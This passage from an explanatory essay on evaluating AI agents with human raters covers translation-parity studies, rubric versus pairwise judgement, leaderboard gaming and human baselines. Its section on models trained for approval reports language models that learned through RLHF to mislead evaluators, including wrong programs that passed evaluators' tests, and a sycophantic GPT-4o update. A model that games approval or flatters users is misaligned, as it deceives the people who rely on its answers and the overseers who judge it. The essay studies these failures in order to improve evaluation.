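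The source texts had also affected Microsoft's own evaluation. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed the crowd workers' scores for only the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations scored significantly higher than the machine translations. The crowd workers had detected this difference, but the mixture of source texts had hidden it. An evaluation of agents could hide a difference in the same way if half of its briefs ask only for facts that any competent system can find on one page.

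The evidence on expertise is more limited because it comes from comparing only two professionals with three researchers. The professionals agreed with each other more than the researchers did (kappa of 0.254 against 0.130), but agreement was low in both groups.

A later round of tests gave more mixed results. By 2019 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main competition, had stopped using translated source texts, but crowd workers and researchers still did the rating. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) checked three of WMT's claims with translators and with non-translators who knew both languages well. From English into Russian, both groups significantly preferred the human translation, so the claim of parity failed. From English into German, where WMT had reported superhuman performance, neither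 group had a significant preference, so parity still held.

From German into English, the result depended on which human translation was compared with the machine's. The translators found no significant difference between the machine's version and the human translation that WMT had used as its reference. But they preferred a second human translation to the machine's in 325 of 544 comparisons that were not ties. The only non-translator in this test preferred the machine's version to that second translation 66% of the time and the human's 19% of the time. This rater may be unusual, but an evaluator who had hired only them would have concluded that the machine outperformed a human translator.

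### Professional translators who mark errors

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, ran a much larger test on translations from WMT's 2020 competition. They compared ten translations of 1,418 text segments from English into German, and ten translations of 2,000 segments from Chinese into English. Three of the German translations and two of the English ones were done by humans.

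Professional translators who could see the whole document highlighted up to five errors in each segment and labelled each one by type and severity. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. Three translators from a pool of six marked each segment, and the segment's score was their average. The researchers also collected plain scores from 0 to 6 from crowd workers and from six other professionals. The next table gives the ranks of selected sets under each method.

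| Translations | Original WMT ratings | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English–German** | | | | |
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Best machine (Tohoku) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **Chinese–English** | | | | |
| Human A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 of 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
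| Best machine (VolcTrans) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Error marking ranked every human translation well above every machine translation. The human translations into German had between 0.75 and 1.41 error points per segment, compared with 2.02 for the best machine translation. The human translations into English had 3.43 and 3.62, compared with 5.03.

The original ratings differed from the new ones in several ways. For Chinese–English, for instance, WMT's crowd workers compared each output with a reference translation and never saw the Chinese. The two 0–6 columns give a cleaner test of expertise, because both groups used the same scale and could see the document. Kendall's tau between the crowd's ranking and the error-marking ranking, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.82 for German but only 0.20 for Chinese. For the professionals on the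 same scale, it is about 0.96 for German and 0.98 for Chinese. The professionals also gave three scores per segment while the crowd gave one, which may explain a little of the gap. Without the professionals' ratings, nobody could have known that the crowd workers were nearly good enough for German but close to useless for Chinese.

The crowd was also lenient. Its averages for all twenty sets lay between 4.83 and 5.31, while the professionals' ran from 3.32 to 5.16, so the crowd's scores did little to separate good work from mediocre work. Crowd workers also marked down the paraphrase, an existing translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues think this is because crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. A rater without the right background might likewise mark down a market report for its unusual structure.

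Error marking relies on human judgement, so the ranking it produces could be wrong. A separate group of professionals reached almost the same order by a simpler method, which is some evidence for the ranking, but people with the same training can share the same biases.

Freitag and colleagues then tested automatic metrics, which are programs that typically score a translation by comparing it with a human one. For the machine systems alone, the metrics' average Kendall's tau with the error-marking ranking was 0.64 for German and 0.44 for Chinese. The published ranks imply about 0.33 and 0.29 for the original human ratings, so the average metric ranked the machine systems better than the paid raters had. When the researchers added the human translations, the metrics' averages fell to 0.12 and 0.16. Qwen3 similarly ranked AI systems well on literature reviews but misplaced the human drafts.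 The translation metrics date from 2020, and newer ones trained on human ratings need a separate comparison.

### Setting up the rating

Raters need enough expertise to notice the errors that would matter to the client. The language-technology researchers knew more about translation software than most translators do, but they saw a smaller gap between human and machine than the translators did. For the bicycle report, the evaluator needs someone who has advised companies on entering a market. If such people are too expensive to rate everything, she can have them rate a sample alongside cheaper raters and keep the cheaper ones only if both groups rank the agents alike.

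Raters should see the whole output, the brief and the sources, because they can't see errors of consistency and scope in an extract. They don't have to score the whole output, though. With the number of ratings fixed at 900, Freitag and colleagues got a more accurate ranking by rating three consecutive sentences in each of many documents than by rating longer stretches of fewer documents.

None of the experiments described here varied how much time raters had. In each round of the Microsoft evaluation, 15 crowd workers gave about 280 ratings each in roughly two hours, or one every 26 seconds. That may be enough time to judge a sentence, but a consultant can't trace a market figure to its source that quickly. A sensible approach is to time a few careful raters in a pilot, pay by the hour so that nobody earns more by rushing, and record how long each judgement takes. Raters also learn and tire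 as they work, so the evaluator should shuffle the order of tasks for each of them.

The number of raters each item needs depends on what the evaluator wants to know. One rater per item is enough to rank systems if there are many items. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking (an expected tau of 0.9 with their full results) needed 951 single ratings per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese. A verdict on one report needs more raters. If each rater has a 67% chance of picking the better of two reports, the majority of three independent raters is right 75% of the time and the majority of five 80%. The gain is smaller if the raters share a bias. Even when one rater per item is enough, measuring agreement requires a second rating of some items.

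The same person should rate every agent's work on a given task. In the Chinese–English test, the most lenient translator gave 29% fewer error points than average, and the strictest gave 26% more. If the strictest translator had rated mostly one system's output, that system would have looked worse than it was.

Blinding requires removing names, logos and file details, and randomising which output appears on the left. Style can still reveal the producer, which was also a problem in GDPval. After his tests, Toral asked raters whether they thought people or machines had produced the translations. Asking this takes almost no effort and shows whether the blinding worked, though a rater may also guess correctly because one output is plainly worse.

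The evaluator has to decide how to count ties before seeing the results, since the choice can reverse a finding. When Läubli and colleagues asked raters which text was better English, moving from sentences to whole articles raised the share of ties from 17% to 29%. The share of all comparisons in which raters preferred the human translation fell slightly, from 51.0% to 49.5%, but with ties excluded it rose from 61.6% to 69.2%. An evaluator could use the same judgements to report either that context made no difference or that it favoured the human translation.

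Attention checks catch raters who aren't reading. Läubli and colleagues scrambled the words in the middle of some translations and replaced one rater who did poorly on them. In WMT's 2019 evaluation, fewer than half of the crowd judgements came from workers who passed quality control. Noticing scrambled text takes no expertise, so an evaluator can add a harder check by planting an error that a specialist should find, such as a market size that covers all electric bicycles instead of only cargo bicycles. She should set the rule for excluding raters in advance, or she may be tempted to exclude those who disagree with her.

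Raters may also use AI themselves. Hassan and colleagues noticed that crowd workers hired to translate often used online machine translation, and a rater can just as easily ask a chatbot which of two reports is better. None of these experiments measured how often that happens or how it affects the results. It would probably be worse than random noise, because the evaluator would be paying for human judgement and getting an automated judge with all its biases. Agreement would even rise if several raters consulted the same model. A total ban is hard to enforce and may be unrealistic for professionals who use AI to check documents at work. It is more practical to let raters use AI to find a passage or check a calculation, as long as they disclose it and don't ask for a verdict. Asking raters to highlight the sentence behind each judgement makes copying a verdict harder. The evaluator can also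 look for raters who agree with a popular model much more often than with other raters.

### Rubrics, pairwise judgements and scores side by side

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubric scoring with pairwise judgements in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, using 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against a rubric written by legal experts or compared the same three in pairs. The researchers then checked which method recovered the intended order of quality.

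Pairwise judgements matched the intended order much better than rubric scores did. The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of pairs, while rubric scores put it ahead in only 54.2%, with ties counted as half. When the lawyers' judgements on each task were pooled, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for pairwise judgements and 0.150 for rubrics. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on single criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties, so many of the criteria evidently did not capture what made one answer better than another.

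However, length explains much of this success. The excellent answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. In a follow-up, the researchers regenerated the weaker answers to make them longer than the excellent ones, and returning lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps a longer answer as much as it hurts a shorter one, an excellent answer would beat a weaker one of equal length about 57% of the time, and about two-thirds of its original advantage over 50% was associated with length. Some of the length effect may be legitimate, since a longer legal answer can cover more exceptions. The follow-up tested only pairwise choices, so it doesn't show whether length would have affected rubric scores less.

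*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested a form between absolute scoring and choosing a winner. Professional translators saw one to four Japanese translations of the same English text on the screen, marked the major and minor errors in each, and gave each an absolute score from 0 to 100. They could compare the translations but never had to choose a winner.

| Form | Time | Agreement |
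|---|---|---|
| Rubric for one legal answer | 4.73 minutes (median) | Inter-rater reliability of 0.442 |
| Choice between two legal answers | 1.92 minutes (median) | 66.2% match with the majority of other lawyers |
| One translation scored alone | 77.8 seconds per segment (mean) | Two raters differ by 20.0 points on average |
| Three translations scored side by side | 53.7 seconds per segment (mean) | Two raters differ by 17.0 points on average |

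The lawyers' agreement was measured differently for rubric scores and pairwise choices, so the figures can't show which form is more consistent, but the times can be compared. At $125 an hour, the lower of the two rates that Yang and colleagues used to value the lawyers' work, a rubric score costs about $10 and a pairwise choice about $4, before the cost of writing the rubric. The saving shrinks as the number of outputs grows, because three outputs make three pairs but ten make 45. At these speeds, comparing every pair costs as much as scoring every output once there are six outputs. A ranking model such as Bradley-Terry can work with fewer pairs, but its results are then more uncertain.

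Scoring three translations side by side took 31% less time and reduced disagreement. The translators also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so some of the time saved may come from less thorough checking. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point, which is a small effect if the evaluator mixes the systems at random. In a smaller trial with one translation on the screen, clearer instructions and a tutorial reduced disagreement from 15.9 to 13.4 points, almost as much as the side-by-side layout did, but took about 11% more time.

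In this test, professional raters who saw the whole document scored Gemini 2.5 Pro and a specialised translation system higher than the professional translation in all four layouts. The human translation ranked fifth when translators scored one version at a time and third when they saw three, so the form of the judgement still affects how human translations rank against machine ones.

The lawyers' results with rubrics seem to contradict the success of error marking in translation, since both methods break quality into parts. The results may differ because an error marker can highlight any flaw, while a lawyer with a rubric can score only what its author thought of. That makes error marking a good choice when subtle differences consist of specific mistakes, such as one wrong figure in an otherwise excellent report. Freitag and colleagues also claim that error marking separates close systems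 better than a simple scale does, but their evidence is modest. In their example, two Chinese–English systems differ by 9% of the range between the best and worst translations on the simple scale and by 12% on the error score.

Pairwise judgements suit subtle differences that raters can recognise but not easily list, such as which of two sound reports gives more persuasive advice. They work best when the outputs are similar in length, so the evaluator should set a word limit for the agents or report the win rate separately for pairs in which the longer output is weaker on other evidence. But if both bicycle reports contain the same wrong market size, a pairwise choice won't reveal it. When the client needs to know whether a report is fit to use, raters can look at two or three reports side by side, mark the errors in each, and give each report its own score.

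## Checking whether preferences track quality

Raters' preferences are evidence of quality only if they correlate with an independent measure, such as the number of verified errors, the outcome of the task, or the verdict of an expert who had far more time. Raters may like a report that gets the size of the German market wrong, but a company that enters the market because of that figure loses money. An evaluator can compare preferences with an independent measure on a sample and, if they agree, rely on preferences where no such measure is available.

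A single overall comparison can still mislead her. Suppose that one of two bicycle reports contains a serious error, which a rater notices with probability d. If she notices it, she picks the other report. If she doesn't, she picks the more polished report with probability s. When the sound report is the plainer one, it wins with probability

d + (1 − d)(1 − s).

With d = 0.3 and s = 0.7, raters pick the sound report 51% of the time when the other report is more polished, which is about chance. They pick it 79% of the time when it is also the more polished one. If both cases are equally common, they pick it in 65% of pairs, but almost all of the advantage over guessing comes from the pairs in which the sound report is also more polished. The 65% is therefore weak evidence that preferences track quality, and a better test is how often raters pick the sound report when style and quality conflict.

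### What raters miss

Factual errors are a useful test of whether preferences track quality because they can be verified. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers rate 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for overall quality, and another group mark which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered it much less, although they would matter greatly to anyone who relied on the text.

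In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the language models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. The researchers also marked errors in a subset of the answers and compared their marks with those of the crowd workers. Crowd workers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers had found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, which doesn't show which influenced the other.

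The researchers admit that their own marks are not a strictly unbiased standard, and the models date from 2023. The finding is about how people read confident text, so it may well still hold, but the size of the effect needs to be measured again with current models.

One possible solution is to show raters the AI system's reasoning, which might help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?* by giving 19 undergraduates answers to competition mathematics problems, some with an explanation and some without. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so the difference is about four judgements out of 152 and could easily be chance. It is safest to conclude only that explanations did not noticeably help students who could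 already check the mathematics themselves.

The rest of the evidence in that paper comes from three small language models acting as raters, which agreed moderately with the students (kappa of about 0.5). If 90% of the answers are correct, a rater who accepts everything is right 90% of the time. To avoid rewarding such a rater, Zhu and colleagues divided the right and wrong answers by whether a rater had judged them correctly without the explanation, then averaged the raters' accuracy over the four groups with equal weight. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

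Training made the answers more accurate but did not make the errors easier to spot. For one model, Tulu3.1-8B, the researchers measured how often explanations led raters to reject wrong answers they had initially accepted. The rate was 71.7% after the model's first round of training, which used example answers, and 60.2% after the next round, which used preferences. Preference training may have made bad explanations more fluent. The remaining errors may also have been on harder questions, because the set of wrong answers changes as a model improves.

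Rewriting the explanations in a clearer style did not reliably help the model raters. On factual questions, they did better when a stronger model checked each claim and wrote its findings into the explanation, which raised the balanced score by 0.026 to 0.086. For the bicycle report, a note that the cited source covers all electric bicycles would probably help a rater more than another paragraph of the agent's reasoning.

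Raters' expectations can also affect their ratings. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, randomly assigned 162 people to work with one of six language models on three tasks. A landing page described the model accurately, as a better model, or as a worse model. Before using it, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who had read the unflattering one rated it at 4.79. After the three tasks, the gap was smaller but still present.

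The model's true capability significantly affected the quality of what people produced, but the description did not. Changes in people's impressions of the model were unrelated to the quality of their work and depended instead on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it. The link to expectations is close to true by definition, since people who expected more than they got will usually lower their opinion.

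The study may have found no link between impressions and quality partly because its measure of quality was noisy, which makes any relationship look weaker. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. Morabito and colleagues conclude that preference data, including the votes behind public leaderboards, measure expectations at least as much as the model. Their experiment doesn't establish that for blind comparisons, because every participant saw a model's name. But it gives a strong reason to hide the name, or at least to ask raters what they expect before they start.

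### Models trained to win approval

These weaknesses become more serious once developers train a model on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people will approve of, then adjust the AI system to score highly on it. If raters overlook a certain kind of error, training does not discourage it, and the system may learn to produce errors that are harder to see.

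Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems, both of which have known answers. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, with the story in front of them. The students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

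| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human judgements of the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, votes from a public leaderboard | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

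Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the calculation above, this is like a fall in d. If raters notice a serious error 10% of the time instead of 30%, the plain but sound report wins only 37% of its comparisons, so raters favor the flawed report overall.

The time limit probably explains much of the result for stories. A story had about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. Evaluators chose between two options and were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the model was trained, so they were already close to guessing and had little basis for resisting a persuasive argument. The programmers were in a better position to judge, but they still did worse after the training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but some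 wrong programs passed all of them. These programs were also harder to read, so the evaluators had to depend more on their tests.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later attempt at replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found serious problems with how the team had trained the story models. They examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story. The model in training saw only the beginning, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It could not learn to answer correctly, so it could only learn to sound more convincing. When they reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. In the one setting they repaired, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy.

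Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source, and that shortening texts is common in RLHF software. The experiment is defensible as a test of training with an uninformed judge, but the original paper had presented its setup as standard practice. The criticism applies less to the programming result. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long and had their endings cut off, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that effect.

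Nobody has repeated the human part of the study. Its data still show that approval can rise by several points while correctness stays flat, and evaluators need to know this whatever the cause. But the data are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations had generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable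 ChatGPT* (2025) reported that OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the withdrawal, attributes the flattery partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which weakened the influence of other reward models. Training can exploit a small preference over many examples, even one too weak to show up in a panel of 100 pairs. This may help explain how user feedback could produce so much flattery when Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people choose a flattering answer only about half the time in single comparisons. People may also react differently to flattery about their own ideas than to flattery of a stranger.

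The testers' unease turned out to be a better signal than the user test, but a few experts shouldn't always overrule a user test, because testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out to be fine. It is better to measure what worries them before the launch. For instance, OpenAI could have given both versions a set of bad business plans and counted how often each one praised them.

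### Public preference leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is the best-known ranking of language models by human preference, and one of Wen's reward models was trained on its votes. Anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Hiding the models' names removes the landing-page problem unless voters recognise a model by its style. But voters choose their own questions, nobody checks their expertise, and they may spend only a minute on an answer.

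*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited the Arena from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete there. They found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069 with margins of error of about 20 points each. Chance could easily explain the difference, yet four other models ranked between them. If those margins are 95% intervals, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 21 points too high on average. That corresponds to a 53% win rate against an equal opponent, a small advantage that can still raise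 a model several places in a crowded ranking.

Real differences between versions add to this. Two variants of another model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that means the second would beat the first about 55% of the time. Picking the second is legitimate if users prefer it, but it selects for what Arena voters like rather than for quality in general. The paper's simulated gains are less useful, because they depend on how much the simulated variants differ. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

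In one of the audit's experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It brought only limited benefits on other tasks. This is the most relevant result for anyone who wants to use the ranking for another purpose, because a model can learn to do much better on the questions Arena users ask without becoming much better at writing market reports.

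LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of the paper's claims. It said that the plot behind the 100-point figure had nothing to do with Chatbot Arena, and that open models made up 40.9% of the Arena, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The second disagreement is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and that models with downloadable weights but a less open release received another 29.7%, or 38.6% in total.

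LMArena also said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that this doesn't address the main complaint, because the company still picks the best of dozens of hidden scores. His objection seems right, because counting only votes cast after the release would remove the luck from a published score but not the advantage of having more attempts to please voters.

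The leaderboard remains influential. Morabito and colleagues took the capability scores on their landing pages from its rankings for hard prompts and creative writing. The audit ended in April 2025, so it can't establish whether the current rankings have the same problems. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites the audit and concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than performance in long tasks with real consequences. The point about long tasks is fair, since a vote on a chat answer is weak evidence of how well an agent works for an hour. But the audit's findings of private testing and unequal access to data don't show that voters reward persuasion over truth.

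Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. If its reviewers were right and ties were rare, voters in that sample picked the better response about as often as they would have by chance. This is weak evidence, though, because Surge AI has a commercial interest in the result and the figure depends on how it picked the votes.

### Taking style out of the score

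If raters favour long or well-formatted answers, an evaluator can estimate the size of that effect and remove it from the ranking. She does this by adding a style term to the Bradley-Terry model. Write βᵢ for the natural logarithm of system i's strength and xᵢ for a style measure of its answer, such as the number of words or headings. Then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = βᵢ − βⱼ + γ(xᵢ − xⱼ).

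The coefficient γ measures how much a difference in style changes the odds of winning. The evaluator estimates γ and the abilities βᵢ together, choosing the values that make the observed votes most probable. To remove the effect of style from the ranking, she ranks the systems by βᵢ alone, which is equivalent to setting the style difference to zero.

For example, suppose system A has an ability advantage of 0.2 over system B and its more attractive formatting adds another 0.3. Then z is 0.5 and A wins 62% of comparisons. Without the style effect, z is 0.2 and the win rate falls to 55%, so more than half of A's apparent advantage came from formatting.

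The estimate depends on variation within each system, whose answers are sometimes long and sometimes short. If A always used exactly ten more headings than B, and there were no other systems to compare, no number of votes could separate the effect of the headings from A's ability. The method also corrects only for features the evaluator has measured. If the model counts only words and headings, any votes a system gains from a confident tone will be attributed to its ability.

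A harder problem is that style can be part of quality, as it may have been when the lawyers preferred longer answers. Raters who reward length may be responding partly to substance, but the model attributes everything that varies with length to γ. If so, setting the length difference to zero removes credit that the longer report deserved. The same correction can therefore be right for a system that pads its answers but wrong for one that uses the space well.

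An evaluator can't tell from the votes alone how much of the style effect is legitimate, but an experiment can help. The evaluator makes a plain and a polished version of several reports, keeping the content of each pair identical, and asks raters to choose between them. Suppose the polished versions differ in style from the plain ones about as much as A's reports differ from B's, and that they win 55% of the time. The effect of style by itself is then ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. The other 0.1 of the original 0.3 style effect probably reflects content that tends to come with the style, so A keeps an advantage of 0.3, which corresponds to a win rate of 57%.

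Even the corrected win rate depends on a judgement about what the client needs. If a clear layout helps her find the recommendation, she may want to pay for it even though the content is the same. An evaluator can make that judgement visible by publishing the win rate with and without the correction. If the systems rank in the same order both ways, the judgement makes little difference to the comparison.

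### When preferences do track quality

Chandna and colleagues' corrected version of Wen's experiment gives the most direct evidence. They used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy on the two-option questions rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model and the reasoning but cut the stories again, accuracy hardly rose above guessing, so access to the full story accounted for most of the improvement.

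A judge trained on casual users' preferences can therefore reward correct answers if it is given the information needed to check them. This result covers only one setting and one kind of question, and no people rated the repaired model's answers. In related work, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness. The models improved at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

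Preference rankings also seem to get large differences right. Morabito and colleagues ordered three models from each of two families by public rankings, citing Chatbot Arena, and found that people produced better work with the higher-ranked models. The gaps were very wide in one family, which consisted of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5. The result doesn't show whether rankings are informative for two current models that are ten points apart, and it relies on the same noisy scores from GPT-5.

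In tests by Freitag and colleagues, professional translators ranked systems almost identically whether they gave simple scores or marked errors, so their overall impressions evidently took the errors into account, at least on average over many texts.

The raters or judges in the story and translation cases had the source and could use it. Large differences in quality and many judgements also help, because they keep a small bias from deciding the ranking. An evaluator has none of these advantages when the raters have five minutes, no sources and two reports of similar quality.

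### Checks an evaluator can run

Planting an error is the easiest way to get an independent measure of quality, because the evaluator knows exactly what is wrong. But passing an easy check proves little, as with scrambled text. Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt, and raters scored these below the other answer more than 97% of the time, yet the same crowd of raters underestimated factual errors. Raters also showed a halo effect by marking the misplaced answers as less factual, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false.

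A planted error should look like a mistake the agent could make. Besides the wrong market size, the evaluator could start the bicycle report's growth forecast in a year with a subsidy or cite a source that doesn't support the claim. The altered report should keep the original's length and tone. A specialist should check the original first, because the supposedly sound version may contain a worse error than the planted one.

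Showing a rater the original beside its altered copy makes the test too easy, because the one difference stands out. A better test compares each version with another system's report on the same brief, using different raters for the two versions. Suppose the original wins 60% of its comparisons and the altered copy wins 57%. On the scale of the style example, the error lowers the score by about 0.12, while attractive formatting raised it by 0.3. With preferences like these, an agent would gain more from working on its headings than from checking the market size.

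The evaluator needs about 170 comparisons for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the win rate from 60% to 45%. Detecting a three-point fall would take several thousand, but she rarely needs that much precision. If a serious error doesn't clearly lower the win rate, the preferences are not good enough for her purpose.

She should also ask a separate group to look for errors in the same reports, including the unaltered ones, since a rater who flags everything will catch every planted error. If this group finds the market-size error but the preferences don't change, raters can see the error but don't give it enough weight, and clearer instructions about what the client needs may help. If the group misses it, the raters need more time, better sources or more expertise.

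Evaluators can only plant errors they think of, and a system trained on human approval may make others, like the wrong programs that passed all the evaluators' tests. For each new version of an agent, the evaluator should therefore collect some real outputs that a slow check has shown to be wrong and measure what share of them ordinary raters accept. A rise in that share is a warning even if the overall approval rate has improved, and so is a rise in approval while the number of verified errors stays the same.

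To check the raters' preferences, an evaluator can give a specialist who hasn't seen the votes several hours and the sources for each pair. Because this is slow, the evaluator should choose the most informative pairs. She can draw a random sample from the pairs that raters have already judged to get an overall estimate, then add pairs in which the winner was longer, more confident or better formatted than the loser. If the specialist agrees with the raters in 80% of the random pairs but only half of the added ones, the raters' preferences are useful for comparing agents with similar styles, but not for comparing a terse agent with a polished one.

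## Setting a human performance baseline

Careful raters can't correct for weak human work, so the evaluator has to decide who will do the task, under what conditions, and which human score the agent must beat. She should decide before anyone rates the agent's work, because otherwise she can pick whichever threshold gives the result she wants.

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed language-model benchmark papers and found that 146 compared models with human performance and 305 did not. Existing baselines are often weak. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises the weaknesses that Wei and colleagues found in a 2025 review: small samples of people who were easy to recruit, people and models tested on different items, and no estimate of uncertainty. Each of these can change a conclusion.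 An unrepresentative sample can set the baseline too high or too low, scores on different items cannot be compared, and without an estimate of uncertainty, readers cannot tell whether a difference in scores is due to chance.

### Who counts as human

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), written at Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. The system and the people would do the same tasks in ten areas, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and the evaluator would report the percentage of people that the system outperforms in each area. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile would match almost anyone in it.

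Such a sample has to be large. A group of 100 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the top 1% of the population, and a group of about 300 has a 5% chance. So far this is only a proposal, and the example profiles in the paper are hypothetical.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well an AI system designs machine-learning experiments and interprets the results. Its human baseline comes from 24 paid specialists who had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two specialists attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt at each task became the baseline.

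Who should set the baseline depends on the claim being tested. A broad sample of people suits a claim about general intelligence, because it shows where a system stands among people as a whole. It is of little use to the bicycle maker, because most adults have never written a market-entry report. An agent could outperform nearly all of them and still write a report that no consultant would approve. The bicycle maker is choosing between the agent and a consultant, so consultants should set the baseline.

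Romero and colleagues would go further than a national sample and measure difficulty against the population of the world. If a share p of all people would succeed at a task, its level is

L = −log_B(p),

where the base B sets the size of each step. With B = 10, a task that 4% of people can do has a level of 1.4. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from the people who took a test to everyone else. They checked this by predicting the results of a full sample from those of its subgroups, and the errors were low for the best method. But the human reference then depends partly on a model's beliefs about people, and they tested it on short text questions marked right or wrong. It can't yet provide a baseline for a twelve-page report.

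A low human score can also mean that the answer key is wrong. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgement. On average, their answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they matched only 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. People gave one remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art," an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, but the official answer was "unsupportive". A model that had learned the quirks of this key would appear to outperform people. When people score badly, evaluators should look at the items they missed before concluding that the task is hard.

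### Average, expert and best-attempt bars

Once the evaluator has chosen a group, she still has to choose which of its scores the agent must beat. Suppose that human scores on a task are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation σ of 10. The better of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. The gap is 2σ/√π on average, or 11.3 points, so the expected better score is

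60 + 10/√π ≈ 65.6.

A system that scores 63 therefore beats the average person but misses the best-attempt bar. More attempts raise that bar further:

| Attempts at the task | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 65.6 |
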